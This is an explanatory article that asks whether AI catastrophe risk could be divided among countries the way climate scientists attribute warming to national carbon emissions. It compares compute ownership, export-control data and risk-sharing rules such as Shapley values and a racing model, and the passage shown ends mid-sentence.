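# Can AI catastrophe risk be traced to countries as carbon emissions can?

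## How climate change is traced to countries

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes deaths or damage on a global scale through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, build nearly all of them, but a catastrophe would affect people everywhere.

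Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe takes money for safety research, inspections, secure data centres and emergency planning, and a state that slows its own AI industry also gives up income. If some states created more of the risk than others, they may owe more towards reducing it, and they have less standing to pass the costs to states that created little. Climate negotiators have argued over the same kind of claim since the early 1990s, and scientists can tell them, in fractions of a degree, how much warming each country has caused. Little has been published on whether AI risk could be divided among countries in that way.

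### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose a washing machine hose bursts in an upstairs flat and water ruins the ceiling below. The machine's owner bears causal responsibility, which means she contributed to the damage, whether or not she is to blame. She is also culpable, meaning open to blame for what she did or risked, if a plumber had warned her about a crack in the hose and she ran the machine anyway. If the hose was new and failed without warning, she probably isn't culpable.

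Remedial responsibility is a duty to prevent harm, repair it or pay for it, whatever the duty is based on. The owner of a leaking flat may have to pay for a damaged ceiling even if nobody blames her, because her lease makes each owner liable for leaks. A neighbour with the spare key should go in and shut off the water, although he did not cause the leak and has done nothing wrong.

Emissions accounting measures only causal responsibility. A country's share of past warming does not by itself establish whether the country deserves blame or how much it should pay.

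### Why carbon dioxide is traceable

Carbon dioxide (CO2) suits this kind of accounting unusually well. A tonne emitted in Ohio mixes through the atmosphere within a year or so and warms the planet about as much as a tonne emitted in Shanxi, so accountants can add up tonnes without adjusting for where they were emitted.

Carbon dioxide also persists. Individual molecules move in and out of oceans and plants, but each release raises the atmospheric level more or less permanently on human timescales, as Carbon Brief's *How colonial rule radically shifts historical responsibility for climate change* (2023) explains. Emissions from coal burned in a Lancashire mill in 1860 are therefore still warming the planet.

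Finally, warming rises almost in proportion to cumulative emissions. Two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, because the existing CO2 already absorbs much of the relevant radiation. But oceans and forests take up a smaller fraction of later tonnes, so more of each one stays in the air. Jones, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions*, rely on this result to calculate each country's contribution with a single multiplication:

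ΔT = k × E

Here ΔT is the change in global average surface temperature in degrees Celsius, E is cumulative CO2 emissions in trillions of tonnes, and k is a constant called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific assessment body, estimates k at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes.

In *World's biggest historic polluter*, an analysis for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) estimates that the United States has emitted 542 billion tonnes of CO2 since 1850, out of a world total of 2,651 billion. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, American emissions account for about 0.24°C and world emissions for about 1.19°C, so the American share is about 20%.

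The constant k is uncertain. The IPCC's likely range is roughly 0.27 to 0.63, which would put the American contribution between 0.15°C and 0.34°C. The American share stays at 20% across that range, because the country's figure and the world's are both multiplied by k, which cancels out. Negotiators can therefore settle relative contributions without first agreeing on how sensitive the climate is.

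Methane traps far more heat than CO2 but lasts only about a decade. Methane emitted in the nineteenth century therefore has almost no effect on today's temperature, and adding up all past emissions would overstate its role in warming. Jones and colleagues convert methane emissions to a CO2 equivalent with GWP*, a method that accounts for the gas's short life. They count each tonne of nitrous oxide, which lasts more than a century, as 273 tonnes of CO2.

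### National shares

Counting all three gases, Jones and colleagues found that the United States caused 0.28°C of warming between 1851 and 2021, or 17.3% of the total from those gases, according to CORDIS's *Identifying the culprits of global warming since pre-industrial times*, a summary from the European Commission's research information service. The November 2025 version of the team's dataset, *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions*, covers the years to 2024. The last column below gives approximate values from that version, taken from Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on greenhouse gas emissions and their climate impacts*. The other columns use Evans's totals and the formula above.

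| Country | CO2 since 1850 (billion tonnes) | Share of world CO2 | Warming from CO2 alone | Warming from three gases, to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 542 | 20.4% | 0.24°C | about 0.3°C |
| China | 336 | 12.7% | 0.15°C | 0.2–0.22°C |
| Russia | 185 | 7.0% | 0.08°C | 0.1–0.12°C |

Brazil, India, Indonesia, Germany and the United Kingdom follow, each with roughly 0.04°C to 0.09°C.

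Counting gases other than CO2 raises every country's contribution to warming but lowers the American share, because CO2 makes up an unusually large part of American emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *United States of America's Historic Contribution to Global Warming*, which runs to 2025 and also counts fluorinated gases, puts the American share of the world total at 17.1%, and CO2 accounts for 81% of the country's historic impact. Climate Change Tracker puts China's share at 13.3%, and CO2 accounts for a little more than two-thirds of that country's impact.

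These totals cover 175 years and differ sharply from current yearly emissions. China now produces 32% of the world's yearly fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Its cumulative share is less than half that because most of its growth is recent.

### How the shares move

Physics determines how much warming a tonne of emissions causes. Most disputes about historical responsibility concern which country emissions should be attributed to and from what year they should be counted, and physics does not settle either choice.

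*A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) tested many of them for the two groups of rich countries that the 1992 UN climate convention lists in its annexes. Annex I now has 42 developed countries, including Russia and most of Europe. Annex II is a subset of 23 that are formally obliged to provide climate finance to poorer states.

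| What Beynon and colleagues count | Annex I share | Annex II share |
|---|---|---|
| All greenhouse gases, with land use, since 1850 | 49–51% | 36–39% |
| Contribution to warming since 1850 | 46% | 34% |
| CO2 only, with land use, since 1850 | 51–54% | 38–42% |
| CO2 only, without land use, since 1850 | 62% | 49% |
| All gases since 1850, with colonial emissions moved to the ruling power | 55–56% | 41–44% |
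| All greenhouse gases, with land use, since 1990 | 36–39% | 29–32% |
| Contribution to warming since 1990 | 33% | 25% |

These shares are lower than many specialists expect. When Beynon asked dozens of colleagues and contacts, some of them climate negotiators, virtually all guessed that Annex II countries had produced at least 60% of greenhouse gases since 1850, and most guessed more than 75%. The datasets' estimates of total emissions differ by up to 30% on some measures, but their estimates of the groups' shares differ by no more than a few percentage points.

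**Start date.** Counting emissions from 1990, the year of the first IPCC report, instead of 1850 lowers the Annex I share by about twelve percentage points. Around 40–45% of all greenhouse gas emissions have occurred since 1990, and poorer countries produced most of the growth. Choosing one start year over another makes little difference if both are before about 1950.

Clearing forest also releases carbon. *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?* (Evans, 2021) attributes nearly a third of cumulative human CO2 emissions since 1850 to land use and forestry. Counting these emissions puts Brazil and Indonesia in fourth and fifth place, despite their fairly low fossil fuel use. Estimates for land use are much less certain, however. Beynon and colleagues cite IPCC uncertainties of ±70% for CO2 from land use and ±8% for CO2 from fossil fuels and industry.

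Counting emissions by present borders assigns India the emissions from forests felled under British officials. Carbon Brief tried the opposite assumption, assigning all emissions under colonial rule to the ruling power. Britain's share of historical emissions rose from 3.0% to 5.1%, moving it from eighth place to fourth. The Dutch share rose from 0.5% to 1.4%, largely because of land clearing in Indonesia, and India's total fell by 15%. Carbon Brief treats both assumptions as extremes, with a fair division somewhere between them.

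**Consumption and extraction.** When a factory in China makes a television for a buyer in Ohio, a territorial count assigns the carbon to China and a consumption count assigns it to the United States. Evans (2021) found that counting by consumption adds 0.3 percentage points to the American share of the historical total and takes 1.1 points from China's. These changes are small, though the trade data go back only to 1990. A third method assigns the carbon to the country that extracted the fuel. In *Russia, Saudi Arabia and Australia are largest CO2 exporters of all time*, Evans (2026) found that including exported fuel more than doubles Australia's contribution to warming and more than quadruples Saudi Arabia's.

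The United States has so far ranked first and China second among contributors to climate change, whether one counts emissions by territory, colonial rule, consumption or extraction. But the choice of method can move a middle-sized country far up or down the ranking.

Dividing by population changes the ranking of countries far more. Evans's January 2026 figures put cumulative US emissions per current resident at about seven times China's and 25 times India's. The ranking also depends on which years' populations are used. When Evans divided each country's total emissions by its 2021 population, Canada came first among countries of more than a million people. When he instead added up each year's emissions per person, New Zealand came first, because its very small nineteenth-century population had cleared a lot of forest.

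Beynon and colleagues reject cumulative emissions per person as a basis for dividing costs between countries. In their example, a country of a million people and a country of a billion have equal emissions per person. If the two paid equal bills, each resident of the smaller country would pay a thousand times as much. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the Global Carbon Budget, says in Evans's 2021 article that the atmosphere responds to total emissions, so a per-person figure has to be multiplied by population to reflect a country's effect on warming.

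Another approach is to give every person an equal claim on a safe carbon budget, work out each country's fair share, and count only emissions above that share. Ritchie (2026), in *Which Countries Have Exceeded Their Carbon Budgets?*, finds that Annex II countries, with about 16% of the world's people, account for 60–66% of the excess. In a 2020 calculation discussed by Beynon and colleagues, the anthropologist Jason Hickel assigned 90% of the excess up to 2015 to Annex I countries. The same countries can thus account for half of all emissions and nine-tenths of the excess. This difference comes from the moral premise that everyone has an equal claim, so better measurement would not remove it.

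### The Brazilian Proposal

In May 1997, months before the conference that produced the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil's government proposed using figures of this kind to set emissions targets. Developed countries as a group would cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 30% below 1990 levels by 2020. Each country's share of the cut would depend on how much it had contributed to the rise in global temperature, not on its current emissions. Early industrialisers such as Britain would therefore have had to cut a larger share of their emissions at the time than later ones such as Japan. Countries that missed their targets would pay into a fund for clean development in poorer states.

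The negotiators at Kyoto left the formula out and bargained over percentages instead. The fund became the Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries earn credits by financing emission cuts in poorer ones. The parties sent the scientific question to the convention's advisory body, and research teams spent years testing how the results depended on the choice of start date, gases and climate model.

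Methods for tracing climate change to countries are now strong enough that the International Court of Justice held in 2025 that each state's total contribution can be determined, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026) reports. But no global climate treaty has divided cuts or payments by contribution to warming. Governments that stood to lose from such a formula had no reason to accept it just because the calculations were sound.

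### From companies to heat losses

Researchers have since applied the same logic to companies and extended it from warming to economic damage. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) link individual fossil fuel producers to economic losses from extreme heat. They start with the Carbon Majors database, which records the emissions of large coal, oil and gas producers, and count emissions from both a company's own operations and the burning of the fuel it sold.

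1. They run a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then run it again without one company's emissions. The difference between the two temperatures is that company's contribution to global warming.
2. They translate the global difference into local heat, using patterns from larger climate models to estimate how much hotter the five hottest days of the year became in each region.
3. They apply a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region lost.

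The losses traced to the 111 companies in the study total about $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. For Chevron, the investor-owned company with the highest emissions in the data, Callahan and Mankin give a very likely range of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. The harm fell disproportionately on tropical regions that did least to cause the warming.

The top of Chevron's range is more than four times the bottom, because the estimate goes beyond temperature and each step adds uncertainty. The subtraction in the first step also assumes that no rival would have sold the oil if Chevron had not. That assumption fits the legal test of whether a plaintiff would have suffered the harm "but for" the defendant's actions, but it probably overstates how different the world would have been. The same tonne of emissions can also appear in the accounts of Chevron, the country where a driver burned the petrol,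 and the country where the oil came out of the ground, so these accounts can't be added together even if each is correct.

Callahan and Mankin conclude that science is no longer an obstacle to climate liability claims. But Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) noted that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded, and none of those had led to liability damages.

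### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Three principles compete to turn facts about emissions and wealth into remedial responsibility, and philosophers have raised objections to each.

- Under the contributor pays principle, also called polluter pays, those who caused a problem should bear its costs in proportion to their contribution.
- Under the beneficiary pays principle, those who gained from the activity that caused the problem should bear its costs.
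- Under the ability to pay principle, those with the most resources should bear the costs, whoever caused the problem.

Governments have never chosen just one of these principles. At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit they adopted a compromise, the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states must act but do not all owe the same. Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration bases the difference on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation", which is a contributor pays argument. In the next sentence, developed countries acknowledge a responsibility based on both the pressures their societies place on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command", which adds ability to pay.

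Under the UN climate convention of the same year, states should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. The Paris Agreement of 2015 keeps the phrase and adds "in the light of different national circumstances".

The wording of Principle 7 lets states agree on the principle while disagreeing about its basis. At Rio, the United States put on record that it accepted a special leadership role for developed countries but rejected any reading of the principle that implied international obligations or liabilities on its part.

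The convention also tied the duty to pay to a fixed list of countries, Annex II, but countries' shares of emissions have changed since it was written. Ritchie finds that the Annex II countries' share of excess emissions has fallen steadily over the past decade, and that many of the countries furthest over their fair share, particularly China and the Gulf states, are in neither Annex I nor Annex II.

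## How a country's share of AI risk might be calculated

Climate accountants count tonnes of carbon dioxide and multiply by a constant. Dividing AI catastrophe risk among countries in the same way would require a unit to count in each country. It would also require a rule for splitting a risk that several developers create together, because a developer with a rival close behind may take chances it would not take alone.

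Compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, is the most obvious unit. Frontier models need a lot of it, and the chips that supply it are expensive and pass through customs. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates where these chips are and who owns them, counting them in H100-equivalents. In its *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that performs 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an Nvidia H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

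### Compute by location and by owner

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, according to 何's (2026) Taiwanese news report on the figures, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on less powerful chips.

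Measuring by electricity gives different shares. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that American data centres will have 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 and Chinese ones over 24, out of about 111 gigawatts in the regions it tracks. That gives the United States half and China 22%. But these figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments. They are also hard to check, since published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

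A country's share of AI compute depends on whether it is measured by ownership or location, because American companies build data centres in many countries. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about 25%. Counting other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, would raise the US share further. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

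China's 5% share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%, and adding the upper figure, to about 13%. Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

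No one has a full inventory of AI data centres. Epoch AI tracks individual sites using satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 its survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute (*AI data centers*). China's AI compute is especially hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that the Chinese figures in its chart of Epoch AI's data are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

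### Chinese companies' compute abroad

Neither location nor ownership captures compute that a company rents in another country. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Norwegian data centre. Its Singaporean subsidiary signed the contract with Nscale, a British operator (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). An accountant could assign those chips to Norway by location, Britain by operator, Singapore by customer or China by parent company.

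Such arrangements became common because American export controls applied mainly to the chips themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in June that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. But a Chinese company could usually rent time on chips that someone else owned. Many Chinese companies therefore trained their models abroad, where they could get powerful chips, and ran the finished models at home, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the business magazine *Caijing* (财经). In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its models on an Nvidia cluster in Thailand to get around the controls.

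In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to remote access. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

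"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores nearly 16,000 and a B200 about 36,000, so a customer reaches the threshold with roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's Norwegian chips total about six times the threshold. But the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so it may not apply to chips used only to choose which videos TikTok users see.

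Exporters also now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the US, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). By 1 December, Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia of a temporary halt to shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

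For export control, the United States assigns compute to the country where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. An account of AI risk could adopt the same convention, but nobody yet publishes the data it would need. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out offshore compute that Chinese companies rent, and Epoch AI notes that its smuggling estimates cover only chips that physically entered China. Billing records can also mislead. 财经 found in Nvidia's filings that customers in Singapore account for about 22% of the company's revenue, but that more than 99% of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere.

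### Frontier training and finished models

A count of all AI compute includes much that has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10% to 15%, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Meta owned more chips than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 about half of Meta's chips were used for systems that recommend advertisements and posts. Google used about half of its AI compute for its cloud business, which includes renting chips to other companies.

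All five developers belong to American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The estimates are tentative, and the proportions are changing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled.

Training compute is a closer measure of a country's share of AI risk, because training is the step that creates a new model. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up each country's estimated training compute by year, using models in an Epoch AI database and dividing a multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved. The United States and China now account for nearly all of the total. The calculation leaves out any model without a numerical estimate, and estimates are getting harder to make. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of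 their training datasets or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models.

Counting finished models avoids that problem and narrows the gap between the two countries. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models worldwide in 2025, including 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice. Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, for reasons such as technical advances or heavy citation, and many are not frontier models. A small, cheap model also counts as much as a flagship. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic released 7, but these counts are little help in judging which company created more risk.

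### Investment and use

Data on investment are harder to compare across countries. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and companies worldwide were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. Money crosses borders more easily than chips do. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi are among OpenAI's investors, so counting by the investor's nationality would assign part of OpenAI's work to Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Some governments outside the United States support computing projects in their national interest. These projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, Epoch AI reports, although companies seem to own most of the chips.

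Use matters because a model can do harm only when someone runs it. But companies mostly publish worldwide user totals, and nobody can count everyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are published) on private hardware. Revenue is a rough substitute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This figure probably understates Chinese use, since people can use many Chinese models without paying the developer. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

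### The chip supply chain

Climate accountants sometimes assign carbon to the country that extracted the fuel. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assign compute to the countries that design and make the chips, which gives a share to countries that build few or no frontier models.

American companies design most AI chips. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of global AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, although it began production at an American site in 2025.

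TSMC depends in turn on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on a chip. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements and distinguish positions held by a country's companies from those located on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnam's companies hold one, and its territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of position proves that the government has control.

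The US government can control chips that never enter the United States, because its export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology. For example, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a data centre in Malaysia may need an American licence. Measuring by control instead of manufacture would therefore give Taiwan a smaller share of the risk and the United States a larger one.

The table compares these measures. Where the sources give amounts, the percentages are calculated from them.

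| Measure | United States | China | Others | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute located in the country, acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI; customs and Chinese production data |
| AI chips by number | not given | about 18% | not given | 何; same data |
| Data centre power capacity, end of 2026 | 50% | 22% | 28% | Everlyn and colleagues; all data centres, not only AI |
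| AI compute owned by companies, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | up to 24% | Epoch AI; leaves out smuggled chips and Chinese rentals abroad |
| Training compute of notable models | nearly all, together with China | nearly all, together with the US | very little | Poleg; only models with an estimate |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 53% | 32% | South Korea 5% | Stanford HAI; 95 models chosen by hand |
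| Chip design, by share of compute | over 60% from Nvidia alone | small | not given | Stanford HAI; global AI compute |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | small | small | Taiwan, almost all | Stanford HAI; no percentages given |
| Investment in AI infrastructure, early 2026 | 1.4% of GDP | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | Epoch AI; not a share of the world total |
| AI revenue, as a proxy for use | 91% | 9% | not counted | Epoch AI; two American and six Chinese companies only |

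The United States leads China on every measure that compares the two directly, by ratios ranging from less than two to one for notable models to about fourteen to one for owned compute. Taiwan ranks first if manufacturing is counted and barely appears otherwise. The Netherlands has no row because it contributes the machines that make the chips, which none of these datasets measures.

### Why compute is not like carbon

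A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whoever emits it, but equal amounts of compute can carry very different levels of danger. One company might train a system to rank advertisements, while another uses the same number of chips to train a model that can break into computer networks. The risk also depends on safeguards and deployment. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities and monitors how customers use it takes less risk than one that does neither. A model that answers questions in a chat window has fewer ways to cause harm than the same model working unsupervised with access to bank accounts and servers.

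A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a country's contribution to the risk is

R = d × C

where C is its compute and d is the danger of each unit. The formula looks like the one for warming, but the constant k cancels out of countries' shares of warming because it is the same for all of them. The danger per unit of compute differs from one developer to the next and does not cancel out.

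By location, the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10. If each unit is equally dangerous, the United States accounts for 88% of the two countries' combined risk. The American share falls to 71% if a unit in China is three times as dangerous as one in the United States, and rises to 96% if it is a third as dangerous. Nobody has measured d for either country, and each government has reason to argue that its own d is low.

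The warming from carbon emissions also adds up in a way that the risk from compute may not. Ten small emitters warm the planet as much as one emitter ten times their size. But ten small models may pose almost no catastrophic risk, while one model trained with ten times the compute of each may have abilities that none of the small ones has. The European Union's AI Act reflects this view by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold applies to each model separately, so smaller models do not meet it even if their combined total does.

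The H100-equivalent is an imperfect measure even of processing power. It uses a chip's maximum speed on 8-bit operations and ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips, which affect how fast a model runs. Epoch AI has another index that includes these differences. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The same chips could therefore give a country a different share under each index.

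Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere long after it is emitted, whereas chips wear out or become obsolete within years and a model from 2020 poses little danger today. Knowledge lasts longer, and nearly all current frontier models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Compute records do not capture that contribution, nor do they show when a developer obtained its model's abilities by copying another developer's model.

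Compute is still a useful rough guide to a country's share of AI risk. A country whose companies neither own nor rent much compute is probably not building frontier models, and no plausible adjustment would make Portugal a larger source of risk than the United States. Compute is much less useful for deciding whether the American share is 60% or 90%, and a formula for dividing costs would need that kind of figure.

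### Dividing a joint risk

Even if researchers could measure the danger directly, they would still have to decide how to divide it among countries. In an invented example, two developers, A and B, are in different countries. The chance of a catastrophe is 4% if only one of them builds frontier models, whether A or B, and 12% if both build them and race each other.

Two separate 4% risks would combine to slightly less than 8%. The other 4 percentage points or so exist only because A and B are racing. There are several ways to divide the 12 points.

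| Rule | A's share | B's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in: the risk each creates alone | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Last-in: the risk that would disappear if one stopped | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Shapley: the average over every order of entry | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| In proportion to compute, if A has three times as much | 9 | 3 | 12 |

First-in shares leave out the extra risk from racing, while last-in shares count it in full for both developers and so add up to more than the total. Last-in shares are still the right figures for some decisions. For example, A's government could use A's last-in share to see that stopping would reduce the risk by 8 points. But a treaty that charged each country for its last-in share would charge for 16 points of risk when only 12 exist.

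The last-in method resembles the "but for" test in law, and it can also give shares that are too low. Suppose that A and B each create a 10% risk alone, and together still create a 10% risk, because either would build the same dangerous model. If only one of them stopped, the risk would not change, so each has a last-in share of zero even though together they create the whole risk.

Shapley shares are named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who published the method in 1953. A developer's share is the risk it adds when developers enter one at a time, averaged over every possible order of entry. If A enters first, it adds 4 points and B then adds 8. If B enters first, the figures are reversed, so each developer's share is 6 points. If either developer alone would create the whole 10% risk, each one's share is 5 points.

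Shapley proved that only this method satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Contributors with identical effects get identical shares. A contributor that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing. If there are two separate risks to divide, a contributor's share of the combined risk is the sum of its shares of each. The method also accounts for how much risk each contributor creates alone. If A alone creates a 6% risk and B alone creates 2%, and together they still create 12%, A's share is 8 percentage points and B's is 4.

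Dividing the risk in proportion to compute is easier, because an accountant can estimate compute without imagining worlds in which one developer does not exist. But in the example, this method assigns A three-quarters of the risk because A has more chips, even though A and B are equally dangerous and the extra chips are assumed to make no difference to the risk.

Shapley shares have problems too, because they require a risk estimate for every possible combination of developers. Two developers require three estimates (A alone, B alone and both together), and ten require 1,023. Only one of those combinations will ever exist, and some are hard even to describe. For example, when B uses methods that A published, it is unclear what B would have built if A had never existed.

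The result also depends on whether companies or countries count as contributors. Suppose country X has two developers and country Y has one, all equally dangerous. One developer alone creates a 4% risk, any two create 12%, and all three create 18%. Dividing the risk among companies gives each 6 percentage points, so X has 12 and Y has 6. If the countries are the contributors, X alone creates a 12% risk and Y alone creates 4%. The Shapley shares are then 13 points for X and 5 for Y. The two methods differ because the second treats the race between X's own companies as something X creates alone.

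Suppliers pose a harder problem. Suppose a single American developer creates a 12% risk and needs both Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines to do it. Without any one of the three, there is no risk, so each country has a last-in share of 12 percentage points and a Shapley share of 4. Many people would object to giving the Netherlands as large a share as the United States. The calculation correctly describes what the risk depends on, but it treats supplying a general-purpose machine and choosing to build a dangerous model as the same kind of contribution. Distinguishing between them requires judgements about what each party knew, intended or could control.

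### How racing adds risk

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a simple mathematical model of why two developers together would be more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

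Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and A is ahead of B by an amount Δ.

1. If B stays behind, A wins and B can expect a payoff of s(1 − e), where s is A's level of safety.
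2. If B wants to overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ.
3. Overtaking is worthwhile for B if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
4. To keep its lead, A therefore can't choose a level of safety above Δ/e. If Δ is at least as large as e, A can take every precaution and still win.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, A's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity falls to 0.3, A can be completely safe. Disaster is most likely when the teams are close together and each strongly dislikes the idea of the other winning.

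Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding teams usually raises the risk, and that information can raise it too. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, tend to be more cautious than teams that can all see who is ahead. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a reason to cut back on safety.

The model assumes that each team sets its level of safety with a single choice and can make a powerful AI perfectly safe just by deciding to. Neither is true of real developers. In the model, a team with no rivals would create no risk, whereas A and B in the earlier example each create a 4% risk alone. The model also assumes that a race has one winner, but several developers can release powerful models at about the same time. It explains how competition can add to risk, but it can't be used to calculate how much.

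It does show why an accountant should look beyond whose AI caused the disaster. In the case with a 40% risk, only A finishes its AI, but without B, A would have taken every precaution. Assigning the risk to the AI's developer gives A all 40 percentage points and B none. First-in shares give both zero, because neither is dangerous alone. Shapley shares give each 20.

### Why the rules agree more closely for climate

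Warming is not perfectly proportional to emissions either, so climate accountants face the same choice of rules, but the results differ much less from one rule to another. For example, two countries might together raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air from its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million to 420, with country A responsible for 105 of the extra 140 parts and country B for 35. Their contributions would have the same 3 to 1 ratio as the compute of developers A and B.

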